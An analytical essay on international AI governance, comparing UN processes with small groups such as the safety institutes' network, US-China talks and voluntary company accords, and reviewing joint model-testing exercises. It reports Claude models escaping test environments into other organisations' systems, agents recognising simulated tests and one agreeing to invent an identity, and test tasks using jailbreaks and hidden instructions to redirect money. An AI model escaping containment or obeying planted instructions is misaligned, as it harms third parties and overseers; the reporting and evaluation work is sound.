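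Cost is also part of the problem, because a testing standard that only a rich institute can afford to apply is of little use to the rest, however good it is. The speaker who gave the figure of 118 warned against rules that assume advanced connectivity, computing power and specialised regulators, and noted that in 2025 5G mobile networks covered 70 per cent of people in Asia and the Pacific but only 12 per cent in Africa.

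The civil society accounts don't support a simple preference for the UN, though. The five coalitions want governments to converge on shared frameworks, and one example they give is the Hiroshima process, which the G7 started. They seem to object more to exclusion from future rule-making than to a rule starting in a small group. They were also unhappy with Geneva itself, where women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation and governments had few direct exchanges with anyone else. They asked organisers to help participants from the Global South obtain visas.

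The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) describes a meeting held straight after the Dialogue, where participants wanted to know more about how the agenda is set and asked for inclusion that was more than symbolic. Aneja and Gupta couldn't tell how far the organisers would act on the written suggestions. Taking part in Geneva is better than being left out, but so far it has not given anyone a role in writing tests.

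### Losing the members who want more

Benvenisti and Downs argue that weak states have particular difficulty bargaining because they are numerous and differ widely, so they rarely agree on any one subject. In a national parliament, weaker groups get around this by logrolling, or trading votes, as when one group supports another's roads bill in return for support on schools. Logrolling only works in a forum that decides on many subjects, so weak states can't use it in narrow international bodies.

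Patrick gives a case in which states made such a trade. Many countries without nuclear weapons had little interest in acquiring them and little reason to join a system of controls. To win them over, the nuclear powers agreed to promote peaceful uses of the technology. As a result, the International Atomic Energy Agency has ever since both safeguarded nuclear material and used nuclear techniques to treat cancer and improve livestock.

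In an AI version of this bargain, poorer states would accept common rules on testing and incident reports in return for computing power and training. The elements of such a deal were present in Geneva, where governments gave priority to capacity-building. EJIL: Talk! notes that the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did. Its three contributors think universal access to AI is the one recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments. But if the states that care most about testing can pursue it in the Network, they don't need to offer anything in return for agreement at the UN, and poorer states have less to bargain with.

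How much the wider body loses also depends on how it makes decisions. In an invented example, ten states must choose how strictly to test new models, on a scale from 1 to 10. Their preferred levels are 1, 1, 1, 2, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9. Each state applies the standard of the strictest group it belongs to and goes no further, for fear of putting its companies at a disadvantage. The sum of the ten standards roughly measures how much testing takes place.

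In the first case, every state has a veto, so the least willing state decides. All ten states together can agree only on a standard of 1, so the total is 10 × 1 = 10. If the four strictest states (7, 8, 8 and 9) set their own standard under the same rule, they agree on 7 and the other six stay at 1. The total is then 4 × 7 + 6 × 1 = 34.

If all ten states must instead apply the median preference, each applies 6, because the fifth and sixth preferences are both 6, and the total is 60. If the four strict states leave, the remaining preferences are 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 and 6. The median of these is 1.5, so the six remaining states add up to 9. The four that left apply their own median of 8, which adds up to 32. The total falls to 41.

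If the four form their group but keep voting in the wider body, the median of all ten states is still 6. The other six states each apply 6, which adds up to 36, and the four each apply their own 8, which adds up to 32, for a total of 68.

| Who decides | What the strict four do | The other six apply | The strict four apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least willing state | Stay, with no group | 1 | 1 | 10 |
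| Least willing state | Set their own standard | 1 | 7 | 34 |
| Median, binding | Stay, with no group | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| Median, binding | Leave | 1.5 | 8 | 41 |
| Median, binding | Form a group and keep voting | 6 | 8 | 68 |

The small group does harm only when the wider body can bind its members by majority and the strict states stop voting there. The strict states' own standards then rise by 8 points in total, while those of the other six fall by 27. The two states that wanted 6 have the strongest complaint, because they had the standard they wanted until their allies left. Admitting those two to the group would reverse part of the loss. The group of six would apply its median of 7.5 and the remaining four states would apply 1, for a total of 49, compared with 60 before the strict states left.

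The UN and OECD processes resemble one in which the least willing state decides, since both seek terms that governments in general will accept, and neither binds anyone. The General Assembly can outvote a minority, as it did over the Scientific Panel's membership, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. Natorski similarly concludes that in AI diplomacy as a whole, states keep control of commitments that have no legal force.

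The fall from 60 to 41 can't happen for now, because no body can impose the 60. The Network's members have also kept their seats at the UN, so they can withdraw only effort. And a simple sum leaves out the fact that a point of strictness matters more in a state with frontier developers than in one without any.

Critics can answer that the wider process need not stay this weak. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to work towards mandatory disclosures from frontier companies and enforceable red lines. Such reforms need backing from capable governments, and a government that already gets its test results from a small group has less reason to fight for them. If so, small groups could keep a stronger UN process from developing, though this would be hard to prove or rule out. The New York session in May 2027 should give a first indication, because the Network's members could either press there for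 commitments on testing or leave the subject to their institutes.

### Whether overlapping bodies can do better

The best-known reply is Robert Keohane and David Victor's *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). A regime complex is a loosely linked set of institutions that deal with one subject under no common authority. The paper argues that such a set can adapt more easily than any comprehensive institution that governments could realistically agree on. If one body fails, the others keep working, and states can try different approaches at once. This flexibility matters most where the hardest commitments depend on one another but governments vary widely in their interest and ability to carry them out. That fairly describes AI testing, where most states couldn't apply a demanding common standard even if they wanted to.

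Keohane and Victor compare the regime complex with what is politically possible, not with the ideal, so their claim is narrower than it may sound. In a London lecture also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) said that an optimal comprehensive regime would be better and that governments should make the best of a bad situation. He still wanted the universal body, the UN's climate convention, to serve as an umbrella over the others. The Dialogue's co-chairs have a similar role in mind for the UN in AI, so the two sides disagree less about the design than about whether anyone will sustain the UN in that role.

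Keohane and Victor also attach conditions. An early version of their paper, from Harvard's Belfer Center, lists six: coherence (the bodies' rules fit together), effectiveness (the rules change what states do), determinacy (the rules are clear enough to follow), sustainability (the arrangement survives shocks such as a change of government), accountability (it answers to the people it affects) and epistemic quality (it keeps up with the science). They judged that the climate arrangements of the time did not meet these standards.

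The AI bodies do best on the last condition, since the institutes employ people to test models. They do worse on clarity, because each government decides what to share. A few elections could test how durable the arrangement is. Coherence is at risk if China and the Network's members develop separate methods.

Accountability is the condition most relevant to the critics' case, and flexibility does little to provide it. Institutes in a loose network can rewrite a test within weeks when the models change, but only members take part. If a health ministry in Peru wanted to know why a test of medical advice included no prompts in Quechua, it could write to one of the institutes, but the institute would have no obligation to reply.

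## The dispute over which small group matters

Supporters and critics of small groups mostly have the Network in mind, but not everyone thinks it is the group that matters. One camp holds that a small group can achieve little unless the United States, China and their developers take part. Another wants middle powers (other states with diplomatic or economic weight) to pool their testing and use their markets as leverage. The US government rejects new international oversight bodies and prefers voluntary commitments from US companies. In the last four months of 2026, leaders and executives put forward several texts that give some idea of how much support each position has.

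### The two home states

A developer's home state is the country where it is based, whose government can press it or order it to change its plans. Britain's institute can find that a model is dangerous and publish the finding. If an American company wants to release the model anyway, the US government has far more power to stop it than the British government does. The Chinese government has the same advantage with Chinese companies. A group that included both the US and Chinese governments could therefore act on its own test results.

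Rivalry is another reason to include both the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that believes this will see any safety rule that only its own companies follow as a handicap. Canada and Japan can't remove that fear by adopting the rule, because the rival it worries about is China.

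Accidents may be the best argument for a direct channel between Washington and Beijing. Suppose an AI agent being tested by an American company reaches the open internet and starts probing the control system of a Chinese port. Officials in Beijing see an intrusion from American addresses and have a few hours to decide whether it is an attack. They need to hear from Washington in that time, and a UN forum that meets for two days a year meets too rarely to help. Models have already escaped from tests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents.

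The two governments have been working towards a channel for such cases since May 2026, when Beijing confirmed they would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both feared that terrorists and criminal gangs would misuse the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising.

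At a White House summit in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, according to a White House fact sheet quoted in Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The leaders also agreed to set up a separate channel for AI-related incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry praised the talks in those terms and, in the same briefing, asked for the UN to have a central role in AI governance.

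Neither government explained how the channel would work. The Greek technology outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the channel had no start date, and that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Bessent was a little more specific on 10 November, saying he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still found no public statement about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

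Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control. Trump said he and Xi both saw some minimal safety measures as a good thing. When reporters asked what those would be, he replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

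So far, the dialogue has produced a military principle and the promise of a hotline, but neither government has announced a joint test. The principle is still worth having, and the UN's AI bodies could not have produced it, because resolution 79/325 limits them to non-military AI. On military AI, a group of two therefore fills a gap in the universal process. The exchange of testing practices is different, because the other 191 UN members also want to know how to test models, and the United States and China have not promised to tell them.

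The dialogue also depends heavily on the relationship between Trump and Xi. In the same week as the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both leaders relied on personal rapport to keep relations steady and that Trump has two years left in office. Unless the Network admits China, the two governments have no joint testing body to fall back on if the talks lapse.

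### Middle powers and their markets

A dialogue between the United States and China leaves out all other countries. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that although none of these countries can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, together they can still preserve meaningful agency over the technology they use.

Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr proposed a way to do so in an October essay for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to open their combined markets only to developers that meet agreed safety requirements, including compulsory testing before release and independent audits. Governments would also pool money for AI safety research institutions, share testing facilities and run a common system for monitoring and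 reporting incidents.

The two parts of the plan depend on each other. A condition on market access would give a developer a reason to let testers use a model before its release. But the condition would do little if no one could check whether the developer had met it, and few middle powers could check this alone.

Suppose a developer earns 100 a year worldwide, and outside testing would cost it 7, including delays. A country that accounts for 3 of its revenue demands the tests. The developer would rather lose 3 than spend 7, so it leaves that market. If five such countries demand the tests together, the developer would lose 15 by leaving, so it agrees to them. A sixth country can then join at almost no extra cost to the developer, which does not have to repeat the tests.

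The threat works only if the developer believes it. Each of the five countries has hospitals, banks and software firms that want the best model, so each government will be under pressure to allow it. If three of them allow it, the remaining two account for only 6 and the developer can afford to leave them. The developer's home government can add to the pressure. Washington might oppose a testing requirement for American models, as it opposed the EU's carbon charges for foreign airlines.

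Conditions on market access are also a poor defence against harm that crosses borders. Five countries can keep a model out of their own hospitals, but a criminal elsewhere can still use it to attack those hospitals. The conditions protect the five countries from such attacks only if the developer decides to test and fix the model for everyone.

LaForge and Orr accept that agreement will be difficult, but cite nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and climate policy as areas where collective action has had some success. They hope middle powers will come to an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 with a common agenda and clear red lines. They also want the plan to encourage the United States and China to adopt stronger safeguards, so even its advocates don't expect middle powers to manage without the two home states.

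Britain's position shows how hard it is to build such a coalition. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that Britain could lead the effort while developing its own role in AI security. Britain has one of the strongest testing institutes in the world, but the institute depends on access to American models. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister quoted in Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, says this is partly why the government will want to stay in step with Washington. Losing access is a practical concern, because the US government has asked developers to withhold models from Britain. Britain has more to contribute to pooled testing than any other middle power, but it may also be among those that would lose most from a confrontation.

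### The American case against new bodies

On 1 September, before a G20 meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said that the United States would press other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026), a report for the technology site The Next Web, describes the US argument as procedural, since it aims to prevent the creation of institutions that could write rules rather than to propose rules that Washington prefers. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation and public safety.

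This position rests on practical and strategic concerns as well as a dislike of regulation. Governments have to negotiate an international body's mandate, budget and staff, and the models will have changed by the time it starts work. The state where developers are based can deal with them directly. The Trump administration also regards AI as a race with China, so it has little reason to help create an institution that would give China a say over American companies.

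Its alternative is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that companies should put in place:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training and after release;
- an internal team to check that these controls work;
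- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to "self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The text leaves open the possibility that legislators will later make the measures law.

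On 3 December, officials met the companies to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), a Reuters report, lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put controls in place to stop models from getting into other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to have" a board committee meet to review compliance.

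These dates are the best evidence for the American approach. If the companies meet them, auditors will be in place about three months after the signing, which is faster than any intergovernmental process discussed here is likely to be. The benefits could also spread abroad without a treaty, because a company that fixes a flaw in a model usually fixes it for customers everywhere.

It is less clear what outsiders would learn. Each company hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. None of the announced terms requires anyone to publish an audit or show it to another government. A health ministry in Nairobi might get a safer model, but it would have to take the company's word for that. The Accord also leaves out some important companies. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended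 the September meeting without signing. No Chinese or European developer signed either.

Washington has also built little capacity of its own to check the companies' claims. Trump's Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, set up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to 30 days of pre-release access. Tanner and colleagues note that the order's only stated purpose for this access is to decide whether a model belongs in a classified category of "covered frontier models", and that the standards agency housing CAISI has only a consultative role. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives CAISI's current name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The American institute receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

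The companies that signed the Accord promised to meet regularly to develop safety standards and best practices. If they do, the government that opposes new international bodies will have helped create a minilateral body of developers whose standards will affect users around the world.

### The Call for Control

Three weeks after the American official spoke in North Carolina, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Hindustan Times (2026) counted 22 leaders supporting it on 21 September, including the president of the European Commission and the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. By the end of October the number had passed 30, according to LaForge and Orr. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the original list.

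The leaders ask developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make scientific expertise and trusted evaluation available in every region. They also ask UN member states to explore a new institution within the UN framework that would set standards, enable verification, and call governments together when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold.

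This last request goes well beyond anything the UN does now, because an institution that enabled verification would need its own laboratories or the right to use someone else's. António Guterres welcomed the idea, but the leaders have only asked governments to explore it. They did not set the thresholds or create an agency, and their signatures place no legal duty on a developer. The group also lacks developers' two main home states, whose governments are best placed to impose such a duty.

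The list of signatories is evidence against the fear that small groups draw governments away from the UN. At least five of the Network's ten members (Australia, Canada, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union) signed a request for a stronger UN role. But signing is easy, and critics could reasonably wait to see whether the same governments offer the UN money and testers.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, most of whom joined by video. The text they produced appears in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, has the most complete official list of signatories. It names nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.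 The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The press report *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) differs from the Dutch list. It counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, including the developer Sakana AI, which the Dutch list omits. Google, Meta and China did not sign. Neither did the United States, although Bessent took part in the discussions.

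The commitments vary in strength. In the firmest, signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a repository that anyone can use, which could hold test protocols and results. For a country without an institute, this may be the most useful commitment in any of the autumn's texts. But the signatories don't say who will run the repository or when it will open, and they leave each government and company to decide what counts as sensitive.

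Developers promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, including during training and internal use, and to disclose known risks. Their promise to support independent evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and must be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that gives outsiders little access could argue that it already complies.

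The signatories recognise the value of classifying incidents in the same way and sharing timely information about them, but they go no further than exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

The signatories give more attention to the Network than to the UN. They recognise that it can help make test methods and results more comparable and more accessible to countries in different regions. They don't ask its members to admit anyone or give it money for the task. Their only references to the UN are to a Security Council meeting on AI in September and, indirectly, to the Call for Control. They mention neither the Dialogue nor the Scientific Panel, although both had presented their work in Geneva four months earlier. Critics of small groups could cite this omission. But short diplomatic texts leave out many things, and two of the signatories, Finland and Norway, had led the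 appeal for a new UN institution.

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA said the Paris Call lacked teeth, and also notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk. The text supports this criticism, since it doesn't require anyone to stop a release after a bad test result or penalise companies that ignore their promises. Macron had described the outcome more favourably the evening before, saying that everyone had made commitments on independent evaluation, alerts after serious incidents and developers' responsibility. His account doesn't answer the criticism, because even sincere commitments can lack consequences.

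An older agreement, made at the Seoul summit in 2024, was stricter in one respect. Its 16 companies promised to define risks they would consider intolerable and "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risks below that level. FE News' *Historic first as companies across the globe agree safety commitments* lists Google, Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu among them, none of which signed in Paris. The Paris signatories refer to the Seoul commitments as groundwork but don't repeat that promise.

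| | Call for Control, at its launch | Paris Call | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |
| Britain and France | No | Yes | Not invited to sign |
| Canada, Finland and Norway | Yes | Yes | Not invited to sign |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | For leaders only | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | For leaders only | Yes | No |
| Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI | For leaders only | No | Yes |

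The signatures of OpenAI and Anthropic give the middle-power camp some encouragement, because two leading American developers made promises to nine foreign governments without waiting for the United States to join. But the promises were voluntary and easy to make, so they are weak evidence of how either company would respond to a threat of losing access to a market.

### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the group to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The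 public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

The Compact has no text yet, so nobody has signed it. Burnham said the AI Security Institute would publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's December summit in Miami. The guardrails don't yet define human control, specify how much access the experts should have or set out what a government should do with a bad result. None of them gives the UN or the Network a role. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's institute, but he did so on behalf of Britain rather than the Network, which Britain coordinates.

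The G20 includes the United States, China and most of the middle powers that LaForge and Orr have in mind, so if the Compact succeeded there, it would partly satisfy both camps. It might even get around the American objection to new oversight bodies, because a government could carry out all four guardrails without one. The third guardrail also resembles the external audits in the White House Accord, although Britain would presumably want someone other than the developer to choose the expert.

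Trump may still refuse. In a September post quoted by the Associated Press, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and in Shenzhen he supported minimal safety measures without giving any detail. The G20 cannot compel its members, though Stan notes that governments cite its agreed language when they act at home. The National reports that the British government has spoken of using its G20 presidency to build a regulatory coalition of the willing. Such a coalition would be easier to achieve, but without the United States and China it would face the same limits as the Call for Control.

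The Manchester summit will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports Burnham's warning that waiting until then would be too slow. His own timetable partly supports the American complaint about the speed of international bodies.

### WAICO and Pax Silica

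China and the United States have also each gathered a larger group around themselves. China's is the new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Xi promoted it that year at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States partly skipped. Tanner and colleagues report that WAICO's tentative headquarters is in Shanghai and that Chinese officials describe the organization as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation.

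The American group is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths. After a summit in Washington in June 2026, its non-binding declaration had 24 signatories, including the European Union, Germany, Costa Rica and Kazakhstan.

Tanner and colleagues describe no testing of AI models by either group. The Chinese academy's initiative to pool evaluation capabilities is separate from WAICO. Pax Silica plans to check cargo. The State Department has offered grants for a system that would verify the origin of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals to speed their passage through customs, with a trial in Panama's ports.

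Both groups could still affect who tests models and how. Testing needs chips, and a supplier can attach conditions to them. WAICO's members might adopt Chinese test methods if training or computing time came with them. Critics of overlapping bodies fear a split between two sets of test methods, and this would make it more likely. For now, Pax Silica, the American grouping, at least leaves its members free to join other groups. The Netherlands joined it in June and signed the Paris Call in November, and the European Union belongs to both Pax Silica and the Network.

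## Whether joint evaluation produces results outsiders can use

The case for small groups depends on outsiders being able to use what insiders produce. A health ministry outside the Network might want a result, such as the finding that a particular model gives safe answers in Kiswahili, or a method it can use to run its own tests. The Network's members carried out three joint testing exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, and so far these have helped outsiders much more with methods than with results.

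### The pilot

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise in the weeks before the Network's first meeting. They wanted to know whether three teams that gave the same tests to the same model would get the same scores. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, and tested it on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores and says that the benchmarks were probably too easy to separate good models from one another.

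One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of maths word problems for schoolchildren. Each team showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American team reported that the model got 96.4 per cent right, the British team 94.8 and the Singaporean team 89.9. The American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples, so the 6.5-point gap between their scores was puzzling.

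The teams exchanged code and logs and read the model's answers together. They traced the difference to two settings: the maximum length of an answer, and how the scoring program picked the final number out of the text. Either setting can cause a correct solution to be marked wrong. Suppose a problem asks how many eggs a shopkeeper has left after buying three boxes of 12 and breaking four, and the model correctly works out 32. If the length limit cuts the answer off before "32" appears, the program finds no answer. If the model adds that this makes two dozen and 8 more, and the program takes the last number in the text, it records 8.

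Once the teams had aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the Americans' original 96.4%. An outsider who saw only the two original scores could not have found the cause of the gap, because finding it took both teams' code and logs.

Debugging could not settle the other disagreement, which was over scores on SQuAD2.0. This reading comprehension test includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes something up. Its score, F1, combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gives). The American team got 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. The other two gave only basic instructions, though Singapore added four examples.

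All three scores were correct, but they measured different things. The American score is a better guide to what the model can do for a skilled user, and the British one to what it does for somebody who just types in a question. A regulator with a pass mark of 75 would approve the model on two of the scores and reject it on the third. The institutes responded by reporting a range of scores for different ways of prompting, which is more honest but leaves the regulator to decide which part of the range matters.

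### Ten languages

In the pilot, the American team had also tested Llama in fourteen languages and found that it did much worse in Yoruba and Swahili than in English. In the second exercise, which they reported in February 2025, the members tested whether safeguards also weaken in languages other than English. Singapore and Japan led this part, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

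The testers started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions). Members translated them, in full or in part, into nine languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Singapore ran the prompts on two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or not. People fluent in each language checked these marks and overrode any they disagreed with.

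On average, reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable response to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

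Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing set-up affected the results. The larger disagreements were between the judge and the human reviewers, who differed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages. The rates were highest for Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15.0 per cent).

In one set of 400 answers from the Japanese team's results, the judge rejected 41. The human reviewers rejected the same 41 and another 40 that the judge had passed. A government relying on the judge alone would have thought that about 10 per cent of the answers were unacceptable, while the reviewers' figure was about 20 per cent.

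The judge often failed to flag answers that began with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test required and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the reviewer thought the detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

Human reviewers were inconsistent too. French and English reviewers reached different verdicts on similar answers about disabling copyright protection. The Canadian team pointed out that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for a copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016. Only one person reviewed the Telugu answers. Another country could reuse the prompts, but it would need to check the marking against its own laws and find its own speakers of the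 language.

Outsiders can do less with the scores. The testers named the two models but labelled their results "Model A" and "Model B", so a ministry can learn that safeguards are weak in Kiswahili but not which model to avoid. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), a shorter summary, also warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that any system is safe to release.

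The same summary describes a cybersecurity part of the exercise, in which Britain tested Mistral Large on a public set of hacking tasks and an internal French set. This time the members agreed on the prompts beforehand, so they didn't have to reconcile their results afterwards, as they had to in the pilot.

### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents. All the members except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of tests, one led by Singapore on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and one led by Britain on cybersecurity.

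For the fraud and leakage tests, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were harmless but contained a trap. For instance, a user might ask the agent to summarise a file containing a hidden instruction to send the user's money elsewhere. A safe agent would ignore that instruction and finish the summary.

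One agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 per cent. These rates reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent could fail a harmless task either by refusing it or by using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30 per cent of harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. In some runs, the agents also recognised that the environment was simulated. In one such run, the agent agreed to invent an identity for a social security application while describing the task as an exercise.

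Grading was harder than in the previous exercise. The testers used two judge models this time and kept the models' marks off the reviewers' main marking sheets, because reviewers could previously see the judge's marks. One judge's marks differed from the reviewers' on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other's on 23 to 41 per cent. The judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Grading in those languages would therefore need the most human checking, but their speakers may have the fewest trained people to do it.

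For the cybersecurity tests, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two downloadable models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and each body varied different settings. Changing the agent's instructions made no significant difference, although instructions had mattered a great deal in the pilot's reading test. The choice of benchmark mattered most. One model solved about 67 per cent of the puzzles in Intercode and about 10 per cent of those in Cybench, the harder benchmark.

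The testers also found mistakes in the tests. In one puzzle, the instructions had the agent open a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was named "encrypt.py", and that alone caused four of the ten attempts to fail. Any government that downloaded the same public benchmark would get the same mistake, but it could use the published list of faults to avoid blaming the model.

Outsiders could also save money by running smaller tests. Going from five attempts per puzzle to ten hardly reduced the uncertainty, and allowing an agent more than a million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per attempt added almost no successes. The original settings of ten attempts and 2.5 million tokens per attempt allowed up to 2.98 billion tokens per model across the 119 puzzles. Five attempts of a million tokens each would lower that limit to 595 million, a fifth as much. But these findings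 come from tests of two models from 2025. The Network's later guidance refers evaluators to British research in which larger token budgets raised success rates on cyber tasks, so a government that used the cheaper settings today might underestimate a newer model.

The Network may not have published a joint exercise since. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), published this November, examined all three and found none since. If so, outsiders have no joint results for the models people now use.

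### What the members agree on

Since then, the members have concentrated on written guidance. After their San Diego meeting in December 2025, they published a short paper the following February, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. It contains eight principles for evaluators:

- Decide what the evaluation is for before designing or running it.
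- Describe the methods and choices fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- Match the settings to the purpose, such as finding a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- Check quality both when designing the test and when reading the results.
- Report each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings understandable to people who aren't specialists.
- State how uncertain the results are, and make the tests resemble real use.
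- Consider different languages and cultures.

Following the third principle would have made it clear to readers of the SQuAD2.0 results that the three institutes were measuring different things. Most of the other principles are ordinary good scientific practice, so they are easy for any government to accept but give a trained evaluator little guidance.

Members had not settled five harder questions: whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could cause harm, what to test first when money is short, how much to publish when a test could help criminals, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. A poor country with one small testing team would probably need answers to the questions about money and products before it needed most of the principles.

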